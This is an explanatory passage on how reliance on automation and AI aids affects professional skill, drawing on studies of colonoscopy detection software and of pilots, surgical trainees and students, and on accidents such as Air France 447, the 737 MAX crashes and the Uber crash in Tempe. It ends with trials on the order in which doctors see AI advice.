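Budzyń and colleagues offered two possible reasons why the centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Centres that started with low rates may have had less skill to lose. Alternatively, a centre with a very high rate over three months was probably lucky as well as skilled, so its rate would tend to drop back whatever the doctors did. With 199 patients, Centre 3's starting rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so luck could account for several points of its fall. Luck at individual centres does not explain why the average of all four fell, unless rates were unusually high overall in the period before the software.

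The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. A few individuals may therefore account for much of the overall result, but the researchers had too few procedures per doctor to measure individuals reliably.

Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggested a change of habits instead. The Hospitalist reports that Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves told an interviewer the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". One obvious possibility is that doctors withdrew the endoscope faster, which would give them less time to see each part of the bowel, but this can't be checked because the study has no record of withdrawal times.

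### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53. Half of the examination rooms had detection software, and the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers matched patients examined with the software to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group. They tracked the doctors' results over time with a running total that rises when a doctor finds more adenomas than expected and falls when the doctor finds fewer.

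On the unaided procedures, doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25% kept improving, even though they correspond to the Polish centres with the steepest falls. Those who had started lower showed no significant change.

Three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear, which is an advantage over the Polish study. But doctors can also improve through ordinary practice in that time, which could hide such a loss. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it cannot show how much the 53 would have improved without it.

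In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, part of a later exchange of letters, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the doctors in Okumura's study had found more large adenomas and more cancers when the software was off. They suggested that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's ADR could hold steady or rise while the doctor got worse at finding serious disease, because the ADR counts tiny and large adenomas equally.

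The Japanese group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were few serious lesions and that the patients probably differed. The cancers averaged more than two centimetres across, and a doctor hardly needs software to see a growth of that size. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without the software and 0.7% with it, but it also gives counts of 31 and 16, and 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is 1.3%. The gap in cancers is smaller in the counts than in the percentages, and the gap in high-grade adenomas almost disappears (79 and 72). Either way, the unaided results were better, and the finding concerns what doctors do while the software is running.

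The most direct test of lasting loss comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists perform 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, instead of the ADR, because the Norwegian quality register uses that measure.

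| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software and appear to have kept more than half of the gain. But the three doctors with the highest starting detection rates did 41% of the group's procedures in the first phase and 71% in the last. Even if every doctor's rate had stayed the same throughout, the group's rate would have risen to about 35.8%. An analysis that allowed for differences between doctors found no lasting gain (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). It did not allow for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should raise the number of polyps found,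 so they could have hidden a small loss of skill.

For the experienced doctors, comparing the first and last phases gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. Doctors who gained nothing from the software while it was on may have paid it little attention, and so had little reason to lose anything when it was turned off. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase (one did 14), so the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

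The Polish and Norwegian studies, which share an author in Yuichi Mori, contradict each other less plainly than their conclusions suggest. Researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using the software on other days, but measured the Norwegians' after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the software may weaken unaided performance while doctors use it regularly, and that the effect may fade after they stop.

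### Decay, attention or different patients

These studies leave three explanations for a fall in unaided results. The doctor may have become worse at recognising polyps, which is deskilling in the strict sense. The doctor may recognise polyps as well as ever but search less widely, out of a habit formed on days when the software marks them. Or the doctor may be working as before, on patients who have fewer polyps.

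The best evidence that detection software changes attention is a 2022 study by Joel Troya and colleagues that tracked endoscopists' eyes as they watched colonoscopy videos. With the software on, the endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen, and they mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took this to mean that endoscopists wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected computer help.

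Troya's gaze study measured doctors while the software was on. A doctor whose eyes move less because the software is also searching may be dividing the work sensibly, and may search widely again as soon as the software is off. The narrower gaze could explain the Polish fall only if it persisted on days without the software, which the study did not test.

In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, which they describe as clinicians with a reliable tool practising its part of the task less and putting the effort elsewhere. An endoscopist might look less closely at each frame and take more care to flatten the folds that hide parts of the bowel. This would do no harm as long as the software works, and it could help patients.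 The Polish data cannot show whether this happened, because they record how many growths the doctors found but not how much of the bowel they exposed.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and have called for randomised crossover trials. To separate the three explanations, a trial would have to randomise doctors, because their skill is in question. Half would use the software for six months and half would work without it. All would do unaided colonoscopies on randomly assigned patients at the start, during the six months and for some weeks after the software was withdrawn. Each time, the doctors would also watch the same set of videos with known polyps while wearing eye-trackers. Each explanation predicts a different set of results from this trial.

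| Explanation | Unaided work of doctors who use the software, compared with the other group | Same videos each time | After the software goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability to recognise polyps | Worse | Worse, even when a polyp is in plain view | Recovers slowly, with practice |
| Narrower attention | Worse | Gaze covers less of the screen | Recovers quickly once doctors stop expecting help |
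| Different patients | No difference, since both groups' rates fall together | No change | Depends on the patients |

A trial like this would need to be large. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 patients per group if their results were independent, but patients of the same doctor are all affected by that doctor's habits. If doctors' own rates typically vary by about six points and each doctor does 100 unaided procedures, the trial would need about 2,450 patients, or 25 doctors, per group. The Polish study had 19 doctors in all. Measuring each doctor's rate beforehand would reduce the number needed.

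### Which skills pilots keep

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

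Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about while the automation was flying. Those who thought more about unrelated matters tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Their inattention may have let these skills fade, or pilots who were weaker at navigation may have found the automation harder to follow and lost focus.

This does not fit Bainbridge's claim that fine control of timing and force is lost first. A later study, reported by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, fits it better. In a simulator, 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew an approach by hand, without the display that shows a pilot how to steer. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots from the radio beam that marks the correct path, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

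Budzyń and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to their own, but it mainly shows what happens when people practise less. Pilots on both kinds of route use a lot of automation, while a short-haul pilot may land several times in a day and a long-haul pilot only a few times in a month. Long-haul aircraft are also heavier and handle differently, though this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the link with recent practice.

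The two studies can both be right because they assessed different things. Casner rated whether pilots flew acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations, and a pilot can drift further from the centre of the landing beam than before and still land safely. Without practice, hand skills seem to become less precise but remain usable, whereas a pilot who forgets what to do next may be unable to work out a response.

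Research on other tasks has found similar results. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse, which is below the level of roughly 92% of people when they stopped. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones. Jerry Childs and William Spears reviewed research on pilots in 1986 and likewise concluded that the mental and procedural parts of flying decay sooner than control of the aircraft. Polanyi's cyclist could probably still ride after ten years away, though unsteadily at first.

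These results come from people who had stopped doing a task or did it rarely. A doctor with decision support still works every day and loses practice only in the part the machine does. Polyp-detection software does not steer the endoscope, and the Polish doctors reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of patients both before and after it was introduced. The skill at risk is spotting polyps. An insulin-dosing program would instead put the doctor's reasoning about doses at risk, and the aviation evidence suggests that reasoning skills may be the more fragile.

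Embodied skills are still at risk when a machine takes over the physical work, because practitioners lose practice in touch and movement. Surgeons lost feel in this way with the da Vinci robot. None of the studies of colonoscopy or flying measured whether a practitioner's sense of touch fades.

### Trainees who watch instead of doing

People who train with a machine from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced practitioners can lose. The clearest account of how this happens comes from surgery. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with machines, spent two years comparing how surgical residents at five hospitals learned open and robotic surgery, and published the results in 2019.

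In an open operation, the surgeon needs another pair of hands. The resident holds back tissue, cuts and stitches, and takes on more of the operation as they improve, with the surgeon's hands a few centimetres away. A surgeon at a robot's console can control the camera and all the instruments alone, and letting a resident take over slows the operation and adds risk. Residents therefore spent much of their time watching. Hospitals still certified them at the end of their training, though many had little real practice on the robot.

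A minority of residents became competent through methods their training programmes did not officially approve. They specialised in robotic surgery early, often giving up broader experience. They rehearsed on simulators, studied recordings of operations, and found places to operate with less supervision than the rules intended. Their success made it harder for the other residents to learn, because surgeons preferred to give the console to trainees who already knew how to use it.

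Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it does not show how the residents' patients fared. Its strength is that it identifies the mechanism. Residents had been able to learn by helping the surgeon, and the robot removed the surgeon's need for help. The robot made no decisions, so the mechanism has little to do with how clever the machine is.

The same could happen in a radiology department. A resident learns by interpreting a scan and then seeing what a senior radiologist changed. If software marks the scan first, the resident gets less practice searching unmarked images, and the corrections no longer show what the resident would have missed alone. If the department uses software to clear the easy scans, the resident also sees fewer normal ones, and someone who has seen few normal chests will find it harder to notice a slightly abnormal one. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists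 seldom corrected wrong suggestions, and residents who always read with software would reach senior posts with little more unaided practice than those radiologists had.

### Trainees who learn with the software on

Trainees may also learn from detection software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study examined the first 1,000 that each then did alone, without the software.

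| Measure | Trained with software | Trained without software |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a sessile lesion (a flat growth that is easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Median time spent withdrawing the endoscope | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The software was ENDO-AID, which the Polish centres in Budzyń's study also used. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that its frequent false alarms taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, because they had to check every box it drew. The longer withdrawal time supports this, although that figure was missing for 38% of patients.

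The study included 6,000 patients but only three doctors trained in each way, so it is a small test of whether a way of training produces better doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If trainees typically differ by about five points, the averages of two groups of three will differ by about four points through luck alone, so a gap of 5.3 is unremarkable. The reported confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6) omits this variation between trainees because it is calculated as if the 6,000 patients were independent observations. The trainees also had several different mentors, and nobody recorded each trainee's starting skill.

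Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also used software and then worked without it, and they showed neither a lasting gain nor a clear loss. However, they had already done their first 100 colonoscopies when they began, whereas the Kraków trainees had the software while they were still forming their habits. Earlier research cited by Orzeszko and colleagues found that ADR does not improve much after training ends. If that is right, the software's effect, good or bad, matters most in the first few hundred procedures.

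In a randomised trial published in 2022, Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues had 70 medical students practise removing a simulated brain tumour. Students who received feedback from an AI tutor scored better during practice than those taught remotely by an expert. A second analysis the next year found that the AI-tutored students had improved in safety, which the tutor assessed, but moved their dominant hand more slowly and removed the tumour less efficiently. The software could correct only what it measured, whereas a human instructor might have noticed that the students were becoming hesitant.

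A cleaner test of never-skilling comes from outside medicine. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that offered hints instead of answers, or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints than without AI. All the students then took an exam unaided. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as that group.

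Schoolchildren doing algebra differ greatly from residents reading scans, but the comparison suggests why detection software and a chatbot might affect learners differently. A box on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to steer the endoscope there and judge what the growth is. A language model that supplies a complete diagnosis leaves a student much less to work out. Both the hints and the boxes improved performance while they were available, so those results alone could not have shown a teacher which students were learning.

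### What practitioners believe about their own skills

When Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA in the late 1980s, many said they were concerned that they would lose their flying skills with too much automation, and most said they flew part of each trip by hand to keep in practice. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a survey by an American endoscopy society's AI task force in which 95.5% of endoscopists expected AI to have a positive effect on their practice. An endoscopist could believe that and still expect to lose a skill, so the two surveys do not measure the same opinion.

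Surveys are a poor guide to whether skills have declined. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance may speed up the loss of skills and slow their development without the user noticing. The pilots in Wiener's survey who flew by hand saw how well they flew, but a doctor who uses detection software sees only the total number of polyps found with its help. If the doctor's own contribution shrinks while the software's stays the same, the total may fall too little for the doctor to notice, and if the software improves, the total may rise.

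## What happens when the machine fails or hands back control?

A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps may not find out until the software is off. Someone supervising automated controls can discover a similar loss of skill during a takeover, with only seconds to respond. In that time they have to notice that something is wrong, understand what the system is doing, decide on a response and carry it out, and each step is harder for someone who has only been watching.

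### Losing track of the system

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide once they were on their own. The delay could have come from paying less attention, getting different feedback from the task, or processing information passively. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause. A person can approve a suggested route without the comparison of roads that choosing one requires, and so without building up any picture of them.

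In a later experiment, described in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber varied which parts of a simulated control task the computer did. People performed best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions. But when the system failed, people who had been carrying out the actions themselves recovered better, much as Bainbridge had argued. The task was a simulation, and its participants had far less practice than a pilot or an anaesthetist.

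### How long a driver needs

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the interval between a warning or a critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In that time the driver has to notice the signal, understand it, choose a response, and return their hands and feet to the controls.

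The studies yielded 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 181 metres in five. Firm braking on a dry road takes roughly another 80 metres, so a driver who needs five seconds to react stops about 260 metres from where the warning sounded.

Some studies changed one condition and kept the others the same, which shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

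| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +48 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +43 m |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +18 m |
| Looking at a screen that is not hand-held | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −36 m |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −51 m |

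The results for closed eyes and for sound and vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

A slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time available, probably because they used some of it to look around. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. A fast takeover does not mean that the driver is in control, because takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first movement. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

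Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that averages hide the slowest individuals, who are most likely to crash. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen, and the second takeover in an experiment was one second faster than the first. A driver whose first takeover comes after months of uneventful motorway trips is probably slower than the participants in these studies.

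Most of the experiments also gave drivers a clear request to take over. In the accidents described below, the people at the controls got either no request or one without an explanation of what had gone wrong.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two copilots were flying. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what happened next.

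At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. One copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. His colleague noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told him to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

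A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The original fault had long since cleared. The captain's display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds, and the other copilot's did within 61 seconds. The engines worked normally throughout.

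The crew had many signs that something was wrong. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and then a recorded voice repeated "stall" while the airframe shook. But none of the failure messages on the screen showed that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The mark for the stalling speed had vanished from the speed scale, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

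The stall warning became misleading. The computers rejected the wing-angle readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning in the middle of the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

The pilots could feel the shaking, which on the A330 occurs only near a stall. But the copilots' training had also linked shaking with flying too fast, and at one point the copilot at the controls said he thought they were going fast and tried to extend the brakes on the wings. He had experienced stalls only in a few low-altitude demonstrations, when he was expecting them. So although the cue was reliable, he had not had the practice that Kahneman and Klein's standard requires. Airbus sidesticks move independently, so his colleague could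 not feel how far back he was holding his.

The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. It traced this to the copilot's first inputs, a breakdown in teamwork, information missing from the displays and a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. It also questioned the safety assessment's assumption that surprised pilots will first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the procedure, and had often doubted the stall warning. They survived because they stayed close to their original flight path. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that US airlines must now train pilots for stalls and for loss of reliable airspeed.

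### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, the pilots of a Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in daylight and good visibility. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how they let the aircraft get too high, and how the pilot flying then tried to descend faster by selecting another autopilot mode. That mode started a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system.

He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. A display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

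At 500 feet the approach looked good by the two measures that pilots watch most. The lights beside the runway showed the aircraft slightly high, and its speed had just reached the correct 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive because the speed was still falling. The thrust levers were at idle and the descent rate was about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, either of which should have led the crew to abandon the landing. A pilot with a hand on the levers would have had to notice that they were not moving, which is harder than feeling them move.

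The runway lights then turned red to show that the aircraft was too low. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100. Engines at idle take several seconds to reach full power, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late attempt to climb. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had explained the automatic systems inadequately. The pilot flying had 33 hours on the 777, but the instructor beside him had 3,200, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that a board member had heard from other airlines that pilots did not understand HOLD mode well. An investigator replied that Boeing had used the same logic since the early 1980s. Pilots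 probably remained unfamiliar with the mode because it seldom mattered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the two 737 MAX accidents were flying by hand, so they were not out of the loop in the usual sense. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle. It worked only in manual flight and relied on one sensor at a time.

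Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a misaligned sensor. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake to warn him of a stall. The warning was false, but he felt it in his hands and could hardly ignore it. Once the crew had retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

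The Lion Air crew could feel the nose getting heavy and see a wheel beside their knees turning as the tail moved. They also had warnings that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS, and Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned it, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

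A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the electric motor that drives the tail, and completed the flight. Recovery was therefore possible, though an extra pilot in the cockpit had helped them work out what to do.

Bellamy (2019) summarises the contributing causes listed in the Indonesian report as the misaligned sensor, gaps in pilot reporting and training, flaws in the design of MCAS and failures in the oversight of its certification. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Drivers need a few seconds to touch the brake even when a clear signal tells them to take over.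 Three seconds was very demanding for pilots who had to diagnose a system they had never heard of while other warnings sounded.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. A sensor failed shortly after take-off and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

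Investigators disagreed about the crash of Ethiopian flight 302. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* quotes the Ethiopian report, which names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the only probable cause. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, and France's BEA also thought the report neglected the crew's part. Investigators also disagreed about the sensor, which the NTSB thought had probably hit a bird.

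The NTSB may be right that a crew could have saved the aircraft, but of the three crews known to have faced MCAS acting on a false reading, only one did. Pilots were therefore a weak safeguard, even if those in the other two cases could have done better.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the system and to take over if necessary.

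The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the impact. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it did not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, so the operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

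No driver could have acted on that alert, which came more than two seconds too late even for an average takeover in a simulator. The operator could have seen Herzberg for herself, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or slow down. But the operator was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She had been through the same place in automated mode dozens of times without incident.

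The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as contributing causes. A few months earlier, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one. It did little to check whether operators were watching the road, although each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system would not interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

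### Supervised driving on public roads

Private drivers now supervise similar systems in their own cars. In an investigation closed in April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to tell how long the driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In most cases the driver braked in the last second or not at all. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the simulators, so these drivers probably failed to notice the hazard rather than reacted slowly to it.

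Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they face the road. In early 2024, Ford cars using it struck stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA widened its investigation in January 2025 and said that, by design, the cruise control does not respond to stationary objects detected when the car is travelling at 62 miles an hour or more, because doing so would cause too much false braking.

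The driver therefore has to detect a stopped car without help from the cruise control at the speeds where one is most dangerous. After months of feeling the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic, a driver has good reason to expect it to slow for a stopped car too. The system gives no signal that could alert the driver to this mistake, whereas Air France 447 had a stall warning.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The agency had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, for instance by going through red lights or turning into oncoming lanes, and 14 of these involved crashes. Among other things, investigators asked whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in. When a car that has stopped at a red light suddenly sets off, the driver has no approaching hazard to watch for and can only react to the car's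 movement.

Reports like these are a poor measure of risk. NHTSA hears about some of the failures but doesn't know how many times drivers stepped in successfully, or how many miles the cars covered without trouble.

### When a hospital's computers go down

Hospital staff usually have longer to take over than pilots or drivers. When a cyberattack or a fault shuts down the computers, staff return to paper charts, telephone calls and handwritten labels for hours, days or weeks. They can still see and touch their patients, but they lose access to test results, drug records, scans and automatic allergy checks.

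In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues published an analysis of 76 reports of safety problems during failures of electronic records. Nearly half concerned laboratory tests, such as samples labelled with the wrong patient's name or results that never arrived. In 46% of the reports, the hospital either had no procedure for working without the computers or had one that staff did not follow. Staff chose which incidents to report, so the analysis cannot show how often these problems occur.

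Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's data and demand payment, allow a better comparison. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Among patients in the Medicare insurance programme who were already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100. The attack is the most likely reason, because these patients had not chosen a hospital under attack and the researchers compared them with patients at hospitals that were not attacked.

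English data on the WannaCry attack of May 2017 are more reassuring. Saira Ghafur and colleagues found that the infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than usual, but they detected no rise in deaths. That attack was over within about a week, and hospitals reduced the danger by sending patients elsewhere. An attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, caused a longer disruption. King's College Hospital confirmed a year later that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to one patient's death.

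None of this is clear evidence of deskilling. Bedside skill cannot replace the information in blood results, and doctors before computers would also have struggled if the laboratory had closed. To test whether staff have lost the ability to work on paper, researchers would have to compare staff who trained before electronic records with those who trained later, during the same outage.

### What accident records leave out

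Investigators study flights that crashed, but seldom those on which the automation prevented a crash, because nothing happened that anyone had to report. The accident record doesn't include the times an autopilot held the right altitude when a tired pilot would have drifted off it. Even the flights that people saved are hard to count. The BEA knew of other crews who had lost their airspeed readings only because airlines and Airbus had records of them, and the successful Lion Air flight became widely known only because the next one crashed.

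A list of accidents cannot show whether automation does more good than harm. After the Asiana crash, Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew had relied too much on automated systems, but that automation had made aviation safer (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

At first sight, accident rates support the second claim. For each aircraft type, Boeing publishes the lifetime rate of fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft. Per million departures, the rate is about 4 for the 707 of the 1950s and about 0.7 for the 727 of the 1960s. It is about 0.3 for the 737s of the 1980s, which had computers to manage the flight path, and less than 0.1 for the 737s that followed in the 1990s. Airbus compares generations of aircraft from all manufacturers and finds the lowest rates for those whose computers also stop the pilot from stalling or overspeeding.

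But other things changed along with automation. Engines became more reliable, simulators more realistic and weather forecasts better. Airlines trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and air traffic controllers got better radar. Terrain warnings and collision avoidance spread through the fleet, including to older types. The 707's lifetime accident rate covers years when flying was more dangerous in every kind of aircraft.

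Airbus compares old and new types in the same year, which removes some of this difficulty. But airlines that can afford new aircraft also tend to have better maintenance, training and airports, and old aircraft often end up with poorer operators. If a 30-year-old jet crashes more often than a new one, part of the gap is due to the airline. A fair test would compare the same airline's old and new aircraft on the same routes, but fatal crashes are now so rare that few airlines would have any to count.

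The trend has also had exceptions. The 737 MAX, the newest model in its family, had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights before regulators grounded it in March 2019. That is a rate of more than two per million flights, several times that of the 727.

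## Which designs and training keep human judgement effective?

Few airlines would give up autopilots because of these accidents, and few hospitals would go back to paper because their computers might fail. But both can change when a person sees a machine's advice, how the advice looks, which cases reach a person, and how staff keep in practice. Researchers have tested some of these changes in randomised trials, using written cases or photographs instead of patients. Most of the changes meant to preserve skill rest on weaker evidence, or on an analogy with another profession.

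### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who judges a case before seeing a machine's advice can compare the advice with their own judgement, and also gets practice in working out the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with seeing the advice first, among 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised for the task.

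Twenty-seven doctors pasted each case into the system and saw its analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted in the case with their answers. They could then revise those answers. The system could also show where it and the doctor agreed or differed, and critique each diagnosis.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the 43 who saw it second scored 82%. The paper's 75% for ordinary resources is the average score of those 43 doctors' own answers before they saw the AI, not the score of a third group. A second look at the case might therefore account for a little of their rise from 75% to 82%.

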